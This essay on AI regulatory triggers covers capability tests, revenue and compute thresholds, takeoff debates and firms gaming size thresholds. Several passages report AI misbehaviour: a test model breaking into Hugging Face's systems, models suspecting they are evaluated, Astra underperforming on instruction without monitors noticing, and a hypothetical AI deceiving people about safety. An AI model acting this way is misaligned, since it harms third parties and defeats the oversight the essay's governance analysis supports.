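OpenAI acted on its hacking threshold before it was sure that Astra had reached it. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

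By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence, which it set out in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold and released it two days later. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

A Critical rating required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the halt was partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its newest models. The company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August but continued smaller ones under tighter controls.

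The threshold wasn't the only cause of the two-week pause. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI dated the pause from that incident, so the record doesn't show how much of the pause the Critical rating alone would have caused.

The rule's wording also gave OpenAI a lot of freedom. Since the company itself specifies the safeguards, it could end a halt by writing a standard that it already met. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from April 2025, had complained that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the rewrite, which OpenAI announced only on 18 August, eleven days after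 its first warning about Astra.

Still, the rating led OpenAI to isolate its research systems more strictly, encrypt saved copies of the model and require an alignment check before internal use. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. It also trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests. On a set of attempts to trick the model into helping, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some attempts still got past the model's refusals, OpenAI also relied on separate filters and restricted access.

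Three months later, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the same ability independently. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company doing sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models were told only to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy had no weak route left by its designers for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) gives the result, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds the typical time and cost.

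| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this network, because a model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of such a streak. The Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, an approach the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

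The conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off OpenAI's safeguards, which is right for measuring ability, but the result doesn't apply to the public product. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first, so the institute treats the models as having started with a foothold inside the network.

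Even so, the institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the result bears on the second part of the definition, which is carrying out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's evidence had mostly concerned the first part, which is finding unknown flaws. The two sets of tests therefore complement each other, and neither depended on what anyone would pay for the work.

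### The biology case: passing tests and helping a novice

The evidence on biology is much less direct, since nobody can ethically run the biological equivalent of Zero Energy. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold, which covers help with new weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the judgement on Mythos but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

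The best direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience practical biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some participants could use mid-2025 AI models, while the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

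The models of that period did well on written biology tests but helped people less than their scores suggested, because the test questions were clear and had been chosen by experts. A novice has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the instructions by hand. Someone who can't tell that a sample has spoiled, for example, won't ask the model what to do about it. The threshold concerns what a person can do with the model's help, but a score on written questions measures only the model's knowledge.

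Small gains at each stage of a procedure can also be hard to detect in the final result. Suppose a procedure has five independent stages and a novice has a 60 per cent chance of getting through each one. About 8 per cent of novices would finish. If AI help raised the chance at each stage to 70 per cent, about 17 per cent would finish. A trial of 153 people could easily miss this doubling, because only about nine people finished in the actual trial. Even if ten of the people with AI had completed the tasks instead of about four, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

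The more detailed results are consistent with such an effect. People with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that those models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out an increase in success that would matter if many people tried, and it is far too small to test a risk threshold like the one in the invented example above.

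The trial also provides little evidence about Mythos 5.2. The participants used models that are now more than a year old, and the higher threshold concerns expert teams making something new, not novices repeating known steps. The trial does show why Anthropic shouldn't use written tests alone to trigger a major duty. But a company that waited for a laboratory trial of every model would usually have released the next one before the results came in. Treating Opus 5.5 as above the lower threshold is a reasonable response to that problem, because a mistake would mainly lead to some unnecessary safeguards.

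### Where capability tests go wrong

Most errors in capability testing make a model look less able than it is. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, but a model that fails may have lacked time, good tools or clear instructions rather than ability. The institute accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded on Zero Energy with more time or different prompting. Thesis9 reports that the institute calls even the Astra results "a floor, not a ceiling", and under its own framework OpenAI also treats every such test result as a lower bound.

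Tests may not draw out everything a model can do, so a company can leave a margin by acting before the model's score reaches the level that worries the company. The size of that margin is partly guesswork, because attackers have months after release to improve their methods, while testers may have only days. For example, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a week before the model's launch.

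Models also become too capable for existing tests. According to the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier simulated attack in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts at a 32-step sequence against a weakly defended network. The institute expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer, but two models solved it the first time anyone used it. Once models succeed in every run, a test can't distinguish one that barely passes from one that is far more capable.

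A perfect score may also mean that the answers were in the training data. OpenAI worried about this when Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public only between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A law that named a particular test would therefore go out of date even faster than one that named a FLOP threshold. The law would work better if it named the ability and let an expert body replace the tests.

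Experts can agree on the scores and still disagree about the threshold. How well defended is a "hardened" target? Zero Energy had a design that security experts had reviewed but no human defenders. The security firm Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware, and reports in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that its success rate rose from Sol's 17 per cent to 39 per cent on challenges rated Hard. Neither model solved a single one rated Elite. Someone who thinks a Critical model should manage the hardest real targets could read this as evidence against the rating. (The difficulty ratings are themselves imperfect, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.)

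OpenAI's threshold also no longer distinguishes between its newer models. A cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, had met it too by late October, according to *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Pogorelec, 2026). Both GPT-6.2 models followed in November. The framework has no level above Critical, so future models that are better at hacking can't trigger a further duty until OpenAI adds one.

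The hardest error to correct arises when a model suspects that it is being tested. Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered the possibility in nearly every case in a test of its conduct. Good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of good conduct in use if the model knew it was being tested, although suspicion doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour.

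Capability measures have a narrower problem, because a model can fake failure at a task such as breaking into a network but can't fake success. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms of its own accord, but it does mean that a low score needs support from other evidence, such as the model's results after further training on the same tasks. Without such evidence, OpenAI's framework calls for replacing the measured score with a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

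Testing can itself cause harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so a law that requires dangerous-capability tests should also require secure places to run them.

### Deciding who is covered and what they must do

The Institute for Law & AI objects that nobody can determine a model's danger as certainly as its training compute. This objection is strongest against a law that uses these tests to decide which developers it covers. The makers of thousands of harmless models would have to pay for expensive tests to learn whether they were covered, and they would find out only after training. If experts disagreed about the results, as they could about Astra, a court would have to choose between them before it could penalise anyone.

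This objection is strong against using capability tests as a scope trigger, but much weaker against using them as an action trigger. By the time an action trigger applies, the law has already identified the developer by a simpler measure, such as training compute, and the developer has a model to test. Koessler and colleagues also recommend using a simpler measure for scope and capability tests for action.

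Uncertainty also has a different effect at the second stage. In August OpenAI tightened its security because it could not rule out a Critical capability, long before it had proof. A law that covered every developer unable to rule out a dangerous capability would cover almost everyone, including people who had never run a test. Applying the same standard only to developers already in scope would affect a handful of companies with the money and staff to investigate. For them, doubt can be a reason for caution, at least until better tests settle the matter.

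An action trigger still needs a definite duty. SB 53 lets companies write their own frameworks, so California can enforce only what each company has written. The attorney general can enforce a promise to halt, but has very little to enforce if a company promises only to respond flexibly. A legislature could fix this by writing the duty into law and letting a technical agency choose the tests.

There may also be room for the exception Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, which would bring a developer into scope if its model clearly showed highly dangerous capabilities. For most models the evidence would be too uncertain. But if a small company's model broke into a network like Zero Energy in every run, a regulator could act without settling the finer disputes about measurement.

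## Timing: which measures move before the danger and which after

A rule can use a sensible measure and still take effect too late. A trigger's lag is the date its duty takes effect minus the date the dangerous ability first exists. If a model could break into hospital networks from March and its developer owed extra safeguards only from June, the lag was three months. A negative lag means the duty came first, as it must to prevent a catastrophe.

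The lag has three parts:

lag = adoption delay + measurement delay + legal delay

Adoption delay runs from the day a model gains the ability to the day the measured quantity passes its threshold. Measurement delay then lasts until someone knows this has happened, and legal delay lasts until the duty applies. Revenue has an adoption delay because customers have to find the model and pay for it. For labour substitution, employers also have to reorganise their work. Capability evaluations have no adoption delay, because testers examine the model itself. Research spending can have a negative adoption delay, which means it passes its threshold before the model gains the ability.

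### A new developer under SB 53

Suppose a developer finishes training its first frontier model on 1 January 2027, and the model can already do something dangerous. The developer starts selling access on 1 February, its revenue for the year passes $500 million on 1 October, and its accountants confirm this two weeks later. Because SB 53's threshold applies to revenue in the preceding calendar year, the company becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. The adoption delay is nine months, the measurement delay half a month and the legal delay two and a half months, for a total lag of 12 months. Throughout 2027, the developer has no duty under the act to publish a safety framework.

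The lag could easily be longer. If the company had revenue of $480 million in 2027 and passed $500 million only in 2028, it would count as large from 1 January 2029, two years after it had the model. But a company that was already above $500 million in 2026 would count as large on the day it finished training, so the revenue test causes no delay for OpenAI or Google. The delay affects only newcomers and developers that grow very quickly.

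METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has a measure that helps to show how much can change in a year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model takes. METR runs each model on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results:

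p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b were 1, a model would complete a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, the task length that models can handle would grow about eightfold (2^(11 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 8.3) in the 11 months between the developer's first sale and its new status, from 27 hours to about 220 hours, or more than five working weeks. Over the whole 12-month lag, it would grow tenfold.

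The result depends on which trend continues. The first three rows below use the doubling times that METR (2026) published in January, after it enlarged its set of tasks.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 3-fold |
| 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days | 6-fold |
| 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days | 14-fold |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 8-fold |

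The growth estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89, which would give eightfold growth instead of fourteenfold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore more certain than the horizons, and the SB 53 example depends only on the growth rate.

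But multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, each doubling of task length adds roughly the same difficulty, so an eightfold rise from today's level would be a real advance.

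Statutes set delays in months, but how much models improve in a month can change. At the 2019–2025 pace, the length of tasks models can complete grew less than fourfold during a 12-month lag. At the current pace, it grows tenfold. If that pace continues, task length will grow about thirtyfold between the enactment of Illinois's audit requirement and its start in January 2028.

### Why economic effects come late

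Revenue starts to rise when a developer makes its first sale, but effects on productivity, employment and national output usually take longer to appear, because a business has to change a lot before it benefits from a new technology.

Electricity is the classic precedent. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David describes how slowly American factories adopted it. New York had a central power station by 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in the country's factories. Reaching half took roughly two more decades. Many owners began by replacing the steam engine with one big motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often meant waiting for a new building.

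*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes how such a period affects productivity statistics. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend heavily on new processes, training and software, and statisticians don't count most of that as investment. Suppose a firm's 100 staff produce 100 reports a week, and the firm moves ten of them on to redesigning the work around AI. Output per employee falls by 10 per cent. If the redesign later lets the same 100 staff produce 130 reports a week, productivity ends 30 per cent above where it began, and its path over time looks like a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that, after allowing for such hidden investment in computers and software, American productivity in 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than official figures showed. A productivity measure used as a trigger could therefore fall while AI was becoming powerful.

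METR's trials with experienced programmers suggest a similar gap between ability and benefit. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, open-source developers picked tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (plausible range 2 to 39 per cent). By then, leading models could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour with a 50 per cent success rate, but they did not yet make skilled programmers faster in code they knew well.

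METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. The returning developers were about 18 per cent faster with AI and the new ones about 4 per cent, though both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. One participant completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining.

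The second trial shows that measurement delay can grow as AI improves. Measuring what a tool adds requires people willing to work without it, and they become scarce once the tool is good. METR published the results six months after the trial began and called them only very weak evidence of the size of the change. A regulator using a productivity threshold would have had little evidence to act on.

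Reliability explains part of the gap. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it timed had no prior knowledge of the project. Ordinary work relies on past conversations and other people's judgement, and models do worse when METR grades the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the difference using internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, task lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 times what OpenAI observed in its own research work and 41 times what Google observed. Benchmarks overstate what AI can do in an office. Breaking into an unfamiliar network is also messy work, so benchmarks may overstate some dangerous abilities too, although an attacker needs to succeed only once.

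Law and custom slow adoption further. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short forum post, describes the view that governments could keep strong AI from changing housing or medicine, so output in those sectors would barely change. A hospital has to satisfy its regulator and insurer before it lets AI prescribe drugs, while a criminal group skips those steps and can build its operation around AI without retraining thousands of staff.

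AI may still spread much faster than electricity did, because software needs no new factory buildings and capable models can help firms install and use AI. That would shorten the adoption delay, but a duty tied to economic effects would still apply only after those effects occurred.

### Kokotajlo's case that growth may come second

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, worked out the timing problem for the largest economic measure of all, world output. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he asks when humanity would pass a point of no return, which he defines as "the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk". His argument has four steps:

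1. If world growth speeds up sharply in the next two decades, advances in AI will be the cause, since no other technology looks likely to do it in that time.
2. An irreversible loss of control to AI would also result from advances in AI.
3. The abilities behind one result may differ from the abilities behind the other, and each result follows its own abilities after its own delay.
4. Nobody should therefore assume that the two will come together, and the loss of control may come before the growth.

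Economic growth can speed up only after the danger has arrived, even if economically useful abilities come first. Suppose that in 2030 developers build AI that could transform the economy, but businesses need six years to put it to work. In 2032 developers build AI that could take control, and it needs only one year to do so. The point of no return comes in 2033, three years before growth speeds up in 2036.

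The argument depends mostly on the third step, and Kokotajlo gives several reasons why a loss of control might have the shorter delay. Automating millions of jobs requires AI that is cheaper than the workers, whereas a single system costing $1 million a day might be able to direct a political faction. Speeding up the world economy also requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms. A hostile AI might only need to persuade powerful people that a faulty safety method had worked, after which waiting would work in its favor. Governments might also keep the best AI to themselves during a cold war, so that it never reached the market.

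He also argues that world output is not a dependable warning whichever way the technology develops. If the important abilities arrive close together, AI could go from minor to overwhelming before the economy had time to react. If they arrive separately, either faster growth or the point of no return could come first. He doesn't claim to know the order, and he accepts that growth could speed up at the same time as the point of no return or years before it.

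His historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. Yet world output was still on the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

Kokotajlo warns against relying on this analogy, because other cases might fit better and it isn't clear which part of the history corresponds to AI escaping its makers' control. The analogy is also weak because his argument concerns two effects of one technology, but the ships and guns behind the conquests were different technologies from the steam engines behind the later growth. Disease was also a major cause of the conquests in the Americas. The case shows that a lasting shift in power can happen without a jump in world output, but it is weak evidence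 of how likely that is with AI. World output is also a very broad measure. The trading companies' own sales rose long before 1850, and an AI developer's sales could likewise rise long before national accounts changed.

### Christiano and Davidson

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects slightly weaker AI to transform the economy before anyone builds AI that could overpower humanity. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he argues that people usually build a weaker version of a technology before a stronger one, and that the weaker version is often nearly as useful. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes his prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year.

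In a later comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano describes a simple model in which AI can replace people perfectly and its output triples every year. In his table, human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
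| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and any growth in human output would complete the doubling, so his prediction narrowly holds, but it would fail if AI output grew faster. A government that used 7 per cent growth as its trigger would learn early in year 3 that growth had reached that level, about a year before AI matched all human output. That would be a useful warning of AI that outperforms people in general, but it would come too late for a model that could assist in a biological attack in year 1, when growth was still an ordinary 2 per cent.

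Christiano has become less sure of the prediction. He originally put the chance that it would fail at 30 per cent, or about a third in Scott Alexander's summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). In the later comment he raised it to 40 to 50 per cent, but almost all of that probability lies in cases close to the boundary, where output would still grow a great deal beforehand. He thinks the biggest open question is how much revenue AI earns before it becomes transformative. Tens of trillions of dollars would make the prediction very likely to hold, while tens or hundreds of billions would leave it in doubt.

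Tom Davidson tried to design an economic measure that would not lag behind AI's abilities. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures the share of mental work that AI could "readily" automate, weighted by its economic value in 2020. A task counts if automating it would be profitable, if organisations that made it a priority could make the necessary changes within a year, and if enough computing power existed to run AI in place of everyone doing the task. Davidson considered using GDP growth, which is easier to measure, but noted that bottlenecks could hold it back even while AI's abilities increased explosively.

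He measures the time AI takes to go from automating 20 per cent of tasks to automating 100 per cent. World output was about $100 trillion, and roughly half of it went to workers, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. At 100 per cent, he thinks AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if that were its goal. The median time between the two points in his simulations was 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs took 0.8 years or less, and another tenth took more than 12.5 years.

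On those figures, if a duty began 12 months after AI reached 20 per cent, about a third of the median period would already have passed. In a tenth to a fifth of Davidson's runs, AI would have reached 100 per cent before the duty applied. A regulator using his measure would have to set the trigger well below 20 per cent, but he warns that a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could account for 5 per cent. He also concedes that the share is hard to measure in practice. It resembles the task-exposure scores, on which raters and models disagree widely, but also requires judgements about cost and computing power.

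A regulator can choose capability tests over a growth trigger without deciding which of the three is right. If Christiano is right, a growth trigger would work, but tests would also have had years to detect the danger, so little would be lost by choosing them. If Kokotajlo is right, a growth trigger might take effect too late to matter, and choosing it over tests could be disastrous. Growth would still be worth tracking, since it could reveal that tests had badly underestimated what models can do.

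Astra fits Kokotajlo's ordering for one danger, since its hacking ability reached OpenAI's Critical level without any jump in economic growth. This doesn't contradict Christiano's prediction, which is about AI powerful enough to transform the whole economy.

### How late capability tests are

Capability tests also have delays, mostly in measurement. Testers need at least a partly trained model. METR first adapts its tools to each model and then runs the model six times on every task. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but the process usually takes at least one or two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair, and staff have to check whether the model cheated. Publication can come much later, and METR doesn't have the capacity to test every important model.

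At the November pace, time horizons grow about 9 per cent in two weeks, compared with tenfold over the revenue lag in the SB 53 example.

Astra is an example of this delay inside a company. OpenAI tightened security before it had confirmed the Critical rating, which saved about 25 days, long enough for time horizons to grow by roughly 17 per cent. But its staff had already been using the model, so the stricter security still came an unknown time after the model gained the ability. The safeguards for customers came in time because OpenAI hadn't yet released the model. A test just before release can therefore be early enough to protect the public but too late to stop a thief, or the model itself, from causing harm during internal use. The quarterly summaries that California requires on internal use can arrive even later.

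Developers can shorten the wait by testing at intervals during training or by acting on a forecast. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that one of Anthropic's thresholds, for progress that AI itself accelerates, applies when the company either observes or expects such progress. A rule based on expectations can apply before the ability exists, but it also depends on evidence that outsiders may be unable to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

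Another remedy is to set the threshold lower. If models become dangerous at a horizon H, horizons double every d months and a duty takes effect L months after a model passes the threshold, the threshold should be no higher than

H ÷ 2^(L ÷ d)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a lag of one month, the threshold should be at 82 per cent of the dangerous level. With a lag of 12 months it should be at 10 per cent, where it would catch many harmless models. The threshold also depends on the doubling time, which may change. A legislator who had relied on METR's original seven-month doubling time would have set the threshold for a 12-month lag about three times too high for the pace of late 2026. There is no equivalent formula for revenue, because a developer's sales have no stable relationship to what its models can do.

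### Economic measures that move first

Some economic measures move before the danger because developers have to spend money before they can build anything. The developer in the earlier example, which finished training on 1 January 2027, might have planned in January 2026 to spend $1.2 billion on AI research that year, spent it as planned, and begun the training run on 1 September. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test counts planned as well as past spending, so the plan alone would bring the company into scope.

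| Measure | Date the developer comes under the rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Planned research spending | January 2026 | −12 months |
| Training compute (SB 53) | 1 September 2026 | −4 months |
| Research spending in the previous calendar year | 1 January 2027 | None |
| Two-week capability test after training | 15 January 2027 | +½ month |
| Revenue in the previous calendar year (SB 53) | 1 January 2028 | +12 months |
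| Revenue, for the Illinois audit | 31 March 2028 | +15 months |

How early a measure moves depends on where it falls in the making and selling of a model, not on whether it counts money. A company's finance department could report both planned spending and revenue, but planned spending comes before training compute and revenue comes last. Most of the advance warning comes from counting planned spending. A rule that counted only last year's spending would have first applied to this developer on the day its model was ready, leaving no time to prepare a test or secure the model against theft.

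Investment can move even earlier, because investors fund chips months or years before a model exists, based on what they expect it to earn. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader asked whether the share prices of companies such as Google might rise before output did. They might, and a regulator could track them at almost no cost. But share prices also respond to interest rates and rivals' prospects, and investors have little reason to distinguish a model that can design drugs from one that can also design pathogens. A government could use a surge in investment to decide when to hire testers and build secure facilities for them.

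Spending has the same limitation. In January 2026 the developer's budget would have shown that it might build something powerful within a year or so. It could not have shown whether the model would be able to break into a hospital's computer systems, which a test could answer only a year later. Early notice is useful for duties that need preparation, such as securing data centres and arranging access for outside testers, but a duty to hold back a particular model has to wait for evidence about that model.

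## How firms respond to being measured

A developer that knows which number triggers a duty has a reason to manage that number. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, in writing about monetary policy. Once people know how they are being assessed, they work on the measure instead of what it was meant to track. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, a summer 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of programmers who write long, repetitive code because their employer counts lines.

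*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the legal form of this problem the name "governance misspecification", defined as a legal rule's unsuccessful reliance on a proxy. The term covers more than Goodhart's law, because a proxy can fail without anyone gaming it. In 1992 Congress required makers of digital recording equipment to pay royalties, but the law didn't cover recordings on computer hard drives. MP3 players copied from hard drives, so the law was obsolete within six years. By contrast, the Soviet Union deliberately exploited the wording of a 1967 treaty that banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". It built missiles that came down before completing a full circuit.

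Firms can respond to a trigger in three ways. They can change the reported number and carry on as before, change what they do to keep the true number below the threshold, or avoid finding out what the number is.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, modified its A100 and H100 chips to fit the rule and sold the new versions there. A year later the department banned those too, and the ban took effect less than a week after it was announced. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if companies redesigned a chip around the limit again, "I'm going to control it the very next day". An agency can close a gap like this if it can rewrite its own rule, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions in SB 53.

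### French firms with 49 employees

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a large cluster of firms just below that size. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees still had exactly 49 a year later, while only 4 per cent of firms with 47 employees and 2 per cent of those with 52 stayed the same size.

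Normally the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. In France it jumps at 49, dips just above 50 and then continues along a lower curve. From these distortions, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. (In a 2013 version, Garicano and colleagues had put it above 5 per cent with rigid wages.)

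Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, dispute that firms were really staying small. The cluster appears in the headcounts that employers write on their tax returns, but it disappeared when Askenazy and colleagues recalculated them from payroll records. At the threshold, the share of firms that under-reported their headcount rose from about 50 per cent to 70 per cent. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, and firms with 51 to leave out two.

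A false headcount on the tax return carried little risk, since it didn't affect the firm's tax. But it was often the only public headcount, so unions and employees relied on it. The share of firms with a works council jumped from around 25 per cent to 60 per cent when the declared headcount passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting explained much. Employers who lied risked heavy fines and prison, and the state had 2,190 inspectors. Firms just below the threshold also had longer working hours and more investment per worker, as one would expect if they were avoiding new hires. But the investment figure is weak evidence, because leaving employees out of the count also raises measured investment per worker. Garicano and colleagues see a faint jump in payroll headcounts taken on 31 December, while Askenazy and colleagues see none.

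If Askenazy and colleagues are right, the threshold did less damage to the economy, but the law also protected fewer workers than it appeared to. That would be worse for a safety rule, because firms above the threshold would escape their duties without changing anything. A legislature can reduce this risk by choosing a figure that someone already checks for another purpose, with penalties for errors. Payroll records met that condition in France, and audited revenue generally does too.

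### Banks below $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra rules on American banks once their assets passed $10 billion. Among other things, it capped the debit-card fees they could charge merchants and required them to run their own regular stress tests, a requirement that now starts at $250 billion. The act originally added stricter rules at $50 billion.

Hou and Warusawitharana (2018), in *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, compared the number of banks up to 20 per cent below each threshold with the number up to 20 per cent above it. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, looked at how often banks with $9 billion to $10 billion in assets crossed the $10 billion threshold and stayed above it for a year.

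| What the researchers measured | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Banks just below $10 billion for each one just above | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Banks just below $50 billion for each one just above | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| The same ratio at $25 billion, where no new rule began | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Share of banks near $10 billion that crossed | 15% | 7% |

Unlike the French employers, these banks seem to have changed their behavior. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly. However, Hou and Warusawitharana cite a study by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech in which banks facing the fee cap did not strategically avoid the $10 billion threshold and instead charged their depositors more.

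A later rule change gives stronger evidence that the threshold caused the clustering. From 2020, regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with new ones, including $100 billion and $250 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) reports that clustering below $50 billion then shrank, while banks began to cluster below $100 billion and, less clearly, $250 billion. The rate at which banks grew past $50 billion roughly doubled, although pandemic deposits and inflation also made banks larger. Several banks also crossed the new thresholds, so the rules slowed growth but did not stop it.

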